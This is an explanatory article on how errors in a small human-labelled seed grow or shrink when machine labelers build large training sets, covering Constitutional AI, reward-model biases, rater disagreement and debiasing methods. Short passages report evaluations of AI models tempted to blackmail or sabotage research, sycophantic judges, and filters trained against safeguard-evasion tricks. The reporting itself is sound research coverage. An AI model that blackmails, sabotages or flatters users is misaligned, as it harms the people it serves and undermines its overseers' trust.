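# How errors grow or shrink when a few human labels seed a large machine-labelled training set

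## How does a small amount of human judgment become a large training set?

Many machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as an email marked "spam" or a photograph marked "cat". Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and a large model may need hundreds of thousands of examples. Developers therefore often collect a small amount of human judgment, either a few hundred labels or some pages of written principles, and use it to set up a first model that labels everything else. A second model then trains on those labels. AI companies use this method for concepts such as "harmful", "sycophantic" and "manipulative", where the right label is a matter of judgment and can't be looked up.

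The *seed* is the small human input, which can be labels, comparisons between two answers, or written principles. The *target concept* is what the people who gave the seed meant by it, including on cases they never saw, which make up almost all of the final training data. The *labeler* is the model that learns the concept from the seed and labels the large dataset. Each label it gives is a *machine label* (called a pseudolabel in older papers), and the *student* is the model that trains on these labels. In the simplest version, the student never trains on the seed itself.

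Sometimes the student ends up more accurate than its labeler and sometimes less. The *amplification factor* puts a number on this:

$$\text{amplification factor} = \frac{\text{student's error rate}}{\text{labeler's error rate}}$$

Both error rates are measured on the same examples, against the target concept. A ratio above 1 means the error has grown, and a ratio below 1 means the student has corrected some of it.

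### A robot learns "near"

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues wanted users to be able to teach a robot arm spatial concepts such as "near", "above" and "upright" (*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, 2021). The robot's camera produces a point cloud, a set of points on the visible surfaces of objects. A network that learns directly from point clouds needs thousands of labelled scenes, far more than a user would be willing to label. But training happens in a simulator, which also provides each object's pose (its position and orientation) and the dimensions of a box around it. A small network can learn "near" from those few numbers with little data.

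Their method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, treats a concept as a function $\phi$ that gives each scene $s$ a value between 0 and 1. Write $\phi^*$ for the target concept, $\phi_l$ for the labeler, whose input is the simple description $o_l$, and $\phi_h$ for the student, whose input is the point cloud $o_h$. The method rests on one equation:

$$\phi^*(s) = \phi_l(o_l) = \phi_h(o_h)$$

The poses and the point cloud describe the same scene, so a label computed from the poses also applies to the point cloud. That label is correct only to the extent that the labeler has learned the concept.

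To build the seed, a person answers yes or no to whether each scene the robot proposes shows the concept. Random scenes alone make a poor seed because, for most of the concepts, they contain only about 8 positive cases for every 100 negative ones. The robot therefore mixes them with scenes on which the half-trained labeler is least certain (an output near 0.5) and with slightly altered copies of scenes that received the rarer answer. It also asks a few general questions, such as whether object size matters, and drops the inputs that the person says are irrelevant. The labeler, a three-layer network, trains on the answers. The simulator then generates 80,000 random scenes, the labeler labels them all, and the student trains on the matching point clouds with those labels. With a seed of 500 answers, there are 160 machine labels for every human one. At the speed Bobu and colleagues measured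 for an expert user, 500 answers take about ten minutes.

The experiment covered nine concepts, each tested on 20,000 scenes, half positive and half negative, so guessing scores 50%. After 500 queries the student classified at least 80% of the scenes correctly for most concepts. The same network trained directly on the human answers eventually reached about 70% on the three simplest concepts. On the other six, which depend on the object's shape (for example, which way up a mug goes), it did no better than chance. The small labeler also reached about 80% after 500 queries, so the student seems to have lost little accuracy in learning from it, despite having a much harder input. The figures are too coarse to calculate an amplification factor, but it was probably near 1.

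In a second test, the researchers took 1,000 scenes in which the concept was absent, moved one object to wherever the student's score was highest, and checked the result against the true concept. More than 50% of the final positions were correct, while for several concepts the directly trained network got barely more than 10% right. This percentage isn't comparable with the 80% from the classification test, which used a fixed set of scenes. The optimisation searches for the scenes with the highest scores, and some of those score highly only because the student is wrong about them, so a student that classifies 80% of scenes correctly can still often misplace the object.

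These experiments simulated people with a formula for the true concept, which answered every query correctly. To test the effect of mistakes, Bobu and colleagues flipped a share of the answers at random. The method withstood noise of 1 to 10%, but 25% noise badly damaged the learned concept, and 50% amounts to guessing. The test covered only the small labeler, so it doesn't show how the noisier machine labels would have affected the student. Bobu and colleagues also warn that random flips may be a poor model of how people make mistakes.

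That warning rests on the difference between two kinds of mistake. A *random error* is a wrong label that follows no pattern, so similar examples mostly have the right label. A *systematic error* is a wrong label that recurs on a recognisable kind of example, usually because a person or model has misunderstood the concept. For example, if a user thinks "near" means "touching", they will give the wrong answer for every scene with a small gap between the objects. These wrong answers agree with one another, and another thousand answers from the same user would only repeat the mistake. Even if training tolerates random flips in 10% of labels, it may not tolerate a misunderstanding that affects 10% of scenes.

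In the robot case, the researchers could check every label from every model because they could write the target concept as a formula. "Near", for instance, was a function of distance with a cut-off at 0.3 metres. Nobody can check labels for a value concept like "harmful" this way, because no such formula exists for it.

### Principles in place of labels

The best-known early version for language models is Constitutional AI (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels that marked outputs as harmful. The seed was 16 short principles, plus some worked examples to show the format. One principle was to prefer the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The team said it chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

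The procedure had two stages. The first began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with nearly anything. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. For each answer, the researchers drew a principle at random and had the model critique its answer against that principle, then revise it. They did this four times per prompt. They then trained a fresh model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

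In the second stage, this new model produced two answers to each prompt. A separate *feedback model* received the pair as a multiple-choice question, with a principle drawn at random, and gave a probability that answer A was better. These probabilities were the machine labels, one for each of 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a *reward model*, which they call a preference model. A reward model is trained on preference labels to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train another model, the *policy*. Developers train the policy to produce outputs that the labels favour or the reward model scores highly. Here the policy was the assistant itself. During reinforcement learning, it wrote answers, received scores, and shifted towards the kind of answer that scored well.

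This chain is one step longer than the robot's, because the reward model learns from the feedback model and the policy then learns from the reward model. An error can therefore shrink or grow twice. The policy is also more like the robot's search for the best pose than like a classifier, because its training pushes it towards whatever scores highest.

Bai and colleagues found that training on the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than rounding each one to 0 or 1. When they let the model write out its reasoning first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 even without rounding, and the policy learned more extreme responses. They then limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. A wrong label of 0.6 affects the reward model much less than a wrong label of 1.

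Written principles also change the labeler's task. It has to work out how a principle applies to each case, instead of inferring a rule for new cases from 500 labels. Where the wording leaves something open, the labeler relies on associations from its earlier training, which is one source of misreadings.

### AI preference labels

Constitutional AI started a wider practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing that paid annotators used to do. This costs a small fraction as much as human feedback, but whether the results match depends on the task. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a textbook chapter on the training a model gets after it has learned from general text, offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has more noise (random error) and less bias (systematic error) than AI preference data. This rule comes more from practitioners'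 experience than from measurement. If it's roughly right, replacing people with a model changes the kind of error in the data as well as the amount, and an overall accuracy figure won't show the change in kind.

Many developers combine the two sources. The largest openly described example may be *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI, which started with a pool of 40 million pairs of answers. Human annotators labelled a small "gold" portion under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI tools but had to make the final judgment themselves. A group of strong language models then labelled a larger "silver" portion, with instructions for each pair that included similar gold pairs and their human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Where it was wrong or unsure, they selected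 similar pairs from the unlabelled pool to be labelled next.

The gold pairs served as an *audit set*, meaning examples labelled by both people and the labeler, which developers use to measure or correct the labeler's errors. The Skywork team audited the reward model, the student of the language models, rather than the language models themselves, but the reward model later took over part of the judging. A *round* is one cycle of labelling data, training on it, and using the result to label again. The team completed eight rounds and accumulated about a million pairs.

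After the eighth round, people were no longer involved. The remaining tens of millions of pairs came from public collections and already had labels of varying quality. The best reward model so far and a second one trained only on human-verified data checked those labels against their own scores. If the reward model confidently agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair was added without new annotation. A model used this way is a *verifier*, the term for any model, program or person that decides which synthetic examples to keep. In the end, 26 million pairs were used for training. The resulting reward models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters, beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks, and the team's comparisons indicate that both careful selection and quantity contributed. However, any errors the reward model still had after round eight could affect the selection of millions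 of pairs that no person looked at.

### Classifiers from written rules

In a third arrangement, the label comes before the example. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters to stop an AI model from helping with weapons. They wrote two lists, one of forbidden content (for chemical weapons, "purifying restricted chemicals") and one of permitted content ("explaining high-school chemistry"). A language model without safety training generated requests in every category on the lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed cases in which the first had refused to comply. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known tricks for evading safeguards. They then trained the filters, which were also language models, on the full set.

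The generator writes text to fit a heading, and the heading becomes the label, so nobody has to label each example separately. The label is wrong when the text doesn't fit the heading. If the generator writes farmers' questions about fertiliser permits under "acquiring restricted chemicals", the filter will learn to block those questions.

Sharma and colleagues call the list of permitted content essential for limiting needless refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) goes further, with rules that cover both sides of the line within each topic. They set each harmful behaviour beside related legitimate content, including journalism, victim support, legal and historical discussion, and defensive security work. Its developers fixed these rules before generating any examples. The seed in such a case is a page or more of distinctions, and the treatment of any kind of text they don't cover is left to the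 generator.

Google has gone furthest in reducing the human part. *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world* (Davidson and Harkous, 2026) describes Simula, a system that needs no human examples. Language models break a subject down into a tree of narrower topics, write varied scenarios for each, and make some of them harder on request. To verify an answer, a model is asked separately whether it is correct and whether it is incorrect, because a model asked only the first question tends to agree with anything plausible. Simula is the main source of synthetic data for the classifiers that guard Google's Gemini models. In tests with a larger teacher model and a small student model, harder examples raised the student's accuracy by 10% in school mathematics but lowered it in legal reasoning, where the teacher was weaker.

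### What the laboratories do now

When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of training data, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations to which it might apply, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Future versions of Claude can train on all of these. This seed is much longer than the 16 principles. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a study that builds training data from the 2026 text, counts 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In that study one model, Claude Opus 5, generated the data, rewrote it and scored it. If the model misread the constitution in the same way at all three steps, there was no independent check to catch the error.

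Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the steps of one such pipeline at Anthropic. It produces conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma:

1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user faces a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve the draft.
5. Generate a reply under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
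6. Have Claude review the whole conversation next to the relevant section, and rewrite the reply to fit it.

The researchers trained models on the output and placed them in test scenarios that tempt an AI to blackmail someone or sabotage research. With all six steps, the models misbehaved in about 1% of cases. Without step 4 the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6, in which the labeler goes back to the written seed, it was 19%, so that final step apparently matters a great deal.

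In a related experiment, the same team tried to select the good transcripts from a set showing an AI facing such temptations. Having a language model select them according to instructions cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting by the scores of the reward model then in use did even worse, and the researchers believe this model was poorly calibrated about proper behaviour in that setting.

People still take part in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, along with paid workers who help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports synthetic data, some of it from models the company never released, and says that preference data was used in reinforcement learning.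 It does not say how much of the preference data came from people and how much from machines, so outsiders can't tell how much each shaped what Claude was trained to treat as a good answer.

OpenAI has also turned at least one value concept into a training score. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and used the score as a reward signal. The card does not state whether people or a model gave the scores. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the previous model.

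Some research uses no separate labeler. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model scores its own outputs section by section against a written specification, and also against a checklist it wrote for that task. The product of the two scores is the reward used to train the same model. Because the labeler and the policy are one network, training on its labels can change how it interprets the specification, and therefore how it labels later outputs.

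### A running example

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop manipulating people. Its staff read 500 replies and mark each one "manipulative" or "fine". A machine labeler trained on these 500 labels then labels 100,000 more replies. Of its labels, 8,000 (8%) don't match what the staff meant by "manipulative" and "fine".

Five of the eight points are random errors, spread over all sorts of replies. The labeler marks 2,500 manipulative replies as fine and 2,500 fine ones as manipulative. The other three points all arise because the labeler confuses warmth with flattery used to influence someone. Some replies console a user, or praise work that deserves it, without saying anything false or pushy. These warm, honest replies make up 4% of the data, or 4,000 replies, and the labeler marks 75% of them as manipulative, which gives 3,000 errors.

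| Kind of reply | Number | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but honest | 4,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| All others | 96,000 | 5,000 | about 5% |
| Total | 100,000 | 8,000 | 8% |

For an ordinary reply, about 95 of every 100 similar replies in the student model's training set have correct labels. For a warm, honest reply, only 25 do. The labeler also had few human-labelled examples of this kind to work from, since a random seed of 500 replies would include only about 20. The labeler's random errors cancel out in the total count of manipulative replies, but mistaking warmth for manipulation adds 3,000 to it.

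Suppose a student trains on these labels and is wrong on 6,000 of the same replies. Its overall amplification factor is 6,000 / 8,000, or 0.75. If 3,600 of those errors fall on the warm, honest replies, the factor is 3,600 / 3,000, or 1.2, for that group and 2,400 / 5,000, or 0.48, for all the others. The student has then corrected more than half of the random slips but made the misunderstanding worse, which the overall factor doesn't show.

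## Why do labelers misread concepts about values, and what can be fixed before labelling starts?

The chatbot company's labeler marked 75% of the warm, honest replies as manipulative. Several different causes could produce that figure:

- The 500 replies in the seed included almost no warm, honest ones, so the labels for them were little better than guesses.
- The seed had plenty of warm replies, but most of them were manipulative. "Warm" then predicted the human labels about as well as "manipulative" did.
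- The company wrote a rule such as "don't use emotion to influence the user", which also covers consoling someone.
- The staff who labelled the seed disagreed about warmth, or shared a distaste for it.

Collecting another 500 labels in the same way would help a little with the missing cases but do almost nothing about the other causes.

### Cases the seed leaves out

A random seed has roughly the same proportions as the data, so it contains few or no examples of rare kinds. If a kind makes up a share $q$ of the data, a random seed of $n$ examples contains none of that kind with probability $(1-q)^n$. If the kind makes up one reply in 500, a seed of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none, although the full set of 100,000 replies contains about 200. Suppose these replies supply lines for a con artist in a play. The lines are manipulative, but the replies don't manipulate the user. A labeler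 given no such examples will probably mark most of the 200 as manipulative.

Thin coverage also makes the error hard to find. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, sorted moral judgments by ten basic values from a standard list in psychology. They trained a model on a coarser grouping of the same judgments, then checked its predictions for each of the ten values. The predicted probabilities were reliable for common values and unreliable for rare ones. One value, "stimulation" (a liking for novelty and excitement), accounted for less than 0.1% of the judgments. These all carried the same label, so the researchers couldn't assess the model on that value.

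### Shortcuts that fit the seed

A *shortcut feature* is a property that predicts the labels in the seed without being part of the target concept. If the labels for "warm" and "manipulative" match on nearly every seed example, the seed gives a labeler little basis for choosing between the two, and the difference only appears on new examples. A larger seed doesn't help if the two properties still occur together.

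*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for five such shortcuts in models that judge answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Comparing long answers with short ones wouldn't isolate length, since long answers often contain more information. So a language model rewrote each answer to add only the suspected feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had gone through the same kind of editing. Each feature was tested on 100 questions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority counted as the human verdict. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged the same pairs.

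The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. How often a model picks the altered answer is hard to interpret without knowing how often people pick it. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement was above 50%, which is worse than chance. The general-purpose models had a different bias, picking the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Developers use such models as labelers, so this bias can pass directly into the machine labels.

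Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these habits in the training data. All four reward models had trained on the same public collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, when only one answer used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists the figure was 65.5%. The preference for jargon was therefore slight in the labels and much larger in the trained models. On the edited pairs, people were slightly less likely overall to choose an answer with one of these features (an average correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

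The researchers didn't retrain the models on data without the lean, so some of the bias may come from the language models the reward models were built on. But the evidence fits the idea that a small imbalance in the labels can become a strong rule in the labeler.

### Principles with more than one reading

Written principles avoid some of these problems but create others. One principle in Constitutional AI favours the response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. If a user asks the assistant what it thinks of a bad business plan, "polite and friendly" points to encouragement, while "wise" points to a warning. The principle doesn't rank these qualities, and the labeler may settle the conflict the same way in thousands of similar cases.

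Even an explicit instruction can fail, and the clearest measurement of this comes from judging the quality of research plans, which is very hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 motivating questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The team kept 92 pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference, and estimated that other researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time.

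The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. Guessing would score 50%, and nearly all the other models were within the margin of error of chance.

The researchers' scoring guide included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its motivating question. The models received the same guide, but when both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied on how well the proposals answered it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall score of 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the 18 right. Random errors would leave a model near 50%, so this low score suggests it consistently applied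 a wrong rule.

Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the prompt helped some models and not others. The examples were meant to explain the concept, but models given them often took another shortcut, relying in their justifications on crude rules such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

Strength on other tests doesn't seem to carry over to this one. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Still, none of these scores is close to 77%.

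One reader of *TASTE* on the discussion site LessWrong objected that both the researchers and the models had put in too little effort. Each researcher had roughly ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection is a fair reason to doubt that the labels represent considered expert opinion, but it doesn't explain why models failed to predict the quick opinions that researchers gave.

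The weakness also seems specific to judgments that only human opinion can settle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight AI research problems where performance is measured by a score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human attempts, reaching the same scores with less than half the compute. Success on such problems is therefore poor evidence that a model can label research proposals, or judge whether replies are manipulative, as people would.

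### Disagreement and bias among the people

The 77% figure in TASTE comes from a carefully filtered set. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers with the same scoring guide agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. A labeler trained on the raw scores would have had almost no shared concept to learn.

Raters who disagree with the majority are not always mistaken, but the usual majority vote treats them as if they were. Suppose 60% of raters belong to a group that calls a certain joke harmful nine times in ten, and 40% to a group that does so two times in ten. The overall rate is 62%, which describes neither group. A majority vote records "harmful" and discards the other 38% of the labels, though nobody made a mistake.

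Raters can also share a bias that has nothing to do with their values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions are one source (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). On their account, people who spend long hours on distressing material may start to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Let $p_0$ be the normal probability that a rater prefers the comforting answer, $f$ the share of labels that come from strained raters, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain raises the probability. The average becomes

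$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't change this shift, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of raters. Reward models usually treat the difference between two scores as the log-odds of preferring one answer. On that scale, the comforting answer gains $\log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. This is small for any one pair, but it favors the comforting answer every time.

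Shared conditions also make such a shift harder to detect. If raters work in groups of $n$, and the judgments within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ raters provide only as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with $\rho = 0.1$, that is about 48. The sampling error on a 50% preference goes from under 2 percentage points to about 7, enough to hide a shift of 3.

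Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they haven't tested any of this on preference data. The values of $f$, $\delta$ and $\rho$ are illustrations, and nobody has measured $\rho$ among preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mostly from people who moderate content or label it for safety. Testing one of the predictions, that a taste for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to distressing material, would require records of individual raters that only the companies have. The algebra holds under its assumptions and applies to any bias that raters share, whatever the cause, but whether strain causes such a bias is an open question.

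### Boundary cases and changing criteria

Asking people about cases near the edge of the concept is probably the easiest fix. The robot in the previous section queried people about scenes that its half-trained labeler scored near 0.5. The chatbot company could show its staff a sincere message of condolence beside one that uses the same tender tone to stop a lonely user from logging off. Their answers would distinguish warmth from manipulation better than labels on dozens of random replies would.

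The labeler's own uncertainty isn't enough to find these cases. If it has learned that warmth is manipulative, it may give a condolence a score of 0.95, and a method that looks for scores near 0.5 will never pick that message. Someone has to think of the confusion first, or find it by reading the labeler's output. (How to spend a limited number of human labels on such searches is the subject of a later section.)

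People's answers are also least reliable near a concept's boundary. In TASTE, researchers' medium-confidence judgments matched their colleagues' less than half the time. Keeping only confident judgments with a score gap of at least 2 points raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question, and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. This filter is sensible for building a test but would be risky for building a seed, because it removes the close cases that show where the concept ends.

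Discussion can help, within limits. The TASTE researchers talked through their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Across all confidence levels, agreement with colleagues outside the pair didn't improve (53% before, 49% after), but it rose from 59% to 68% among judgments that the researchers called strongly confident. Some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, which a conversation could clear up. Others were real differences of opinion about whether a technique would work.

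People often work out what they mean by a concept while they label. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners as they graded the outputs of language models and set criteria for automatic grading. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them define the criteria. They wanted to add new ones when they met new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted old ones to fit what they saw. The researchers call this *criteria drift*, though their study is too small to show how common it is. If a staff member's idea of "manipulative" changes at the 300th reply of a seed, the first 299 labels follow an older concept, and the labeler learns a mixture of the two. Staff can quickly recheck the early labels in a seed of 500, but if the concept changes after the labeler has produced 100,000 labels, all of them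 have to be redone.

### Asking which features matter

People can also name a shortcut directly, as users did when they told the robot that object size was irrelevant and it dropped that input. This is harder with text, because warmth isn't a separate column that someone can delete, and telling a language model to ignore something may not work, as the scoring guide in TASTE showed. Deleting the motivating question did work, because it was a separate piece of text. Where developers can remove an irrelevant input, doing so looks safer than an instruction to ignore it.

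The answers may be wrong, too. Most people would say that length doesn't affect quality, but a longer response is sometimes better because it includes something the shorter one omits. A labeler with no access to length would lose that information along with the bias.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

When a feature is part of the text itself, labelers need examples that break the link between it and the label. For the chatbot, these might be two honest replies labelled "fine", one warm and one cool, and two manipulative replies, also one warm and one cool.

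Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a version of this on their reward models. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the suspect feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and kept the original preference, so nobody had to label the new pairs. After the models were trained further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones, their average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their overall scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

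The average combines large gains with some losses:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The method worked well for features that the reward models favored much more than people did. But before the repair, the models chose lists about as often as people did, and chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. The new pairs always put the suspect feature in the rejected answer, so they pushed the models away from lists that people wanted.

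The study uses the majority of raters as its standard, so a rise in disagreement on sycophancy may not be a fault. If raters enjoy flattery and the developer wants less of it, a reward model that disagrees more with the raters could be getting closer to the target concept. The disagreement figure can't be interpreted until someone decides whether the seed labels should express the raters' preferences or the developer's.

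The chatbot company should therefore write some pairs in which warmth is harmless and others in which it is manipulative. If warmth is harmless in every pair, the student model may learn to accept manipulation delivered in a kind tone.

### Correcting the labeler itself

Developers can also change a trained labeler before it labels anything. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family described earlier, and tried to remove each bias with simple linear algebra.

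When a reward model reads an answer, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$, from which it calculates the score. To find the part of $\mathbf h$ that represents length, the researchers averaged the lists for wordy answers and for concise answers to the same questions and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $\mathbf p$. They then subtracted whatever part of each answer's list lay along it:

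$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}} = \mathbf h - \alpha(\mathbf p^\top \mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

The subtraction is complete when $\alpha = 1$ and partial when $\alpha$ is smaller. The reward model needs no retraining, and a modest set of pairs is enough to find the direction.

| Bias | What the tests found | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured wordy correct answers; several newer ones penalised them | Narrowed the gap |
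| Uncertainty | "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6% | Reduced the penalty in all five models |
| Position | Results varied by 2 to 28% with the place of the correct option | Reduced the variation in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models that knew the answer accepted a user's wrong one 24 to 63% of the time | Reduced wrong agreement only at a cost, such as less useful agreement |
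| Style of particular language models | Weak correlation with reward, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Unsuitable, because style is mixed up with content |

The corrections that worked, for length, position and uncertainty, together lowered average accuracy on a general test only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the oldest model, the correlation between reward and length on that test fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

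Subtracting the direction for sycophancy didn't work because the models represent agreement with a user who is right in much the same way as agreement with a user who is wrong, so the subtraction removes both. A labeler that confuses warmth with manipulation could have a similar problem if most of the real manipulation in its data uses warm language.

A correction in the right direction can still do damage if it is too strong. The researchers also tested whether reward models gave higher scores to statements of high confidence when the answer was correct. Full subtraction raised the relevant correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another that was already fairly good at this.

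Repairing a bias can create the opposite one, and this seems to have happened with length. Developers had curated the training data of the newer models to remove the old preference for long answers, and several of those models now rate a short wrong answer above a long correct one too often. Fein and colleagues ran most of their tests on questions with known answers. An overcorrection like this would be much harder to notice on value concepts.

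### Named sub-concepts

Another approach splits the concept into parts that people can inspect. "Manipulative" might become "states something false", "applies pressure", "hides its purpose" and "exploits a weakness". A *concept bottleneck* is a model that first predicts these parts, then calculates its final answer from them alone.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model this way, with ten parts that included helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

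$$r(x, y) = \mathbf w(x)^\top \mathbf c(x, y)$$

where $\mathbf c$ holds the answer's ten scores and $\mathbf w$ holds the weights, which depend on the prompt. Verbosity can count for more in a request for a summary than in a request for a story. A person who sees a large positive weight on verbosity for factual questions has found a shortcut without running a special test for it.

The experiment supports a narrower claim: the model learned the ten parts faster when the researchers requested the concept labels expected to reduce its uncertainty most, rather than choosing labels at random. Its accuracy in predicting overall preferences stayed about the same. The concept labels came from a GPT-4o judge, not people. If GPT-4o applies "honesty" wrongly, the bottleneck reproduces the error under that reassuring name. The main reason to want a bottleneck in a pipeline like the chatbot company's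 is that people could inspect the parts and find and fix such errors, but the study didn't test whether they do.

The list of parts can also be incomplete. If it omits "exploits a weakness", the model must represent that kind of manipulation through the other parts or miss it.

### Keeping value groups apart

When people disagree about a label because they hold different values, the labeler can learn what each group would say, since a sharper definition won't make them agree. In Parappan and Henao's method, the model learns a set of numbers for each value group and adds them to its representation of the text. For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the training also penalises the model when its average prediction for a group differs from the labels that group gave. The groups can be based on the reasons raters write, an expert list of values, or demographic details, which Parappan and Henao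 treat only as a rough stand-in for values.

The main test was calibration within each group. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability have the label. Plotting actual rates against predicted rates should give a line with slope 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. On 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people, a model trained on majority votes had an average slope of 0.74 across 14 demographic groups, while the group-aware model had a slope of 1.02. The group-aware model was also better at ranking conversations by safety, scoring 0.76 against 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, accuracy rose only from 61% to 64%, but calibration varied much less between groups.

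These gains depend on information that a large unlabelled dataset doesn't have. Where the groups came from raters' written reasons, the model was given, for each test label, the group that the rater's reason belonged to. None of the chatbot company's 100,000 new replies comes with a rater or a reason. The labeler can still make a separate prediction for each group, such as a 0.9 probability that one group would call a reply manipulative and a 0.2 probability that another would. But to train the student on a single label per reply, the company has to choose which group's judgment to follow or how to combine them.

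## When does training on machine labels correct the labeler's mistakes?

The chatbot company's student trains on 100,000 machine labels, of which 8,000 are wrong. Suppose the student can distinguish between kinds of reply (recipes, travel advice, condolences) but not between replies of the same kind. It then fits the labels best by giving each reply the label that most replies of its kind have.

For most kinds of reply, about 95 labels in 100 are correct. The student learns the majority label for each kind, so it corrects all 5,000 random errors. For warm, honest replies, 75 labels in 100 are wrong, so the student marks all 4,000 as manipulative, including the 1,000 that the labeler got right.

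| Kind of reply | Labeler's errors | Student's errors | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but honest | 3,000 (75%) | 4,000 (100%) | 1.33 |
| All others | 5,000 (about 5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8,000 (8%) | 4,000 (4%) | 0.5 |

Real students fall between this one and a perfect copy. A network that memorises every label repeats all 8,000 errors on those replies, so its amplification factor is 1. The student in the first section was roughly halfway between the two. The calculation also assumes that the student learns about manipulation only from the labels. The next section covers students with more knowledge than their labeler.

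### What more machine labels can and can't do

Machine labels are cheap, so the obvious response to errors is to produce more of them. Suppose the student labels a reply by a majority vote among $n$ similar replies, each wrong independently with probability $p$. The share of wrong labels among them has an average of $p$ and a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

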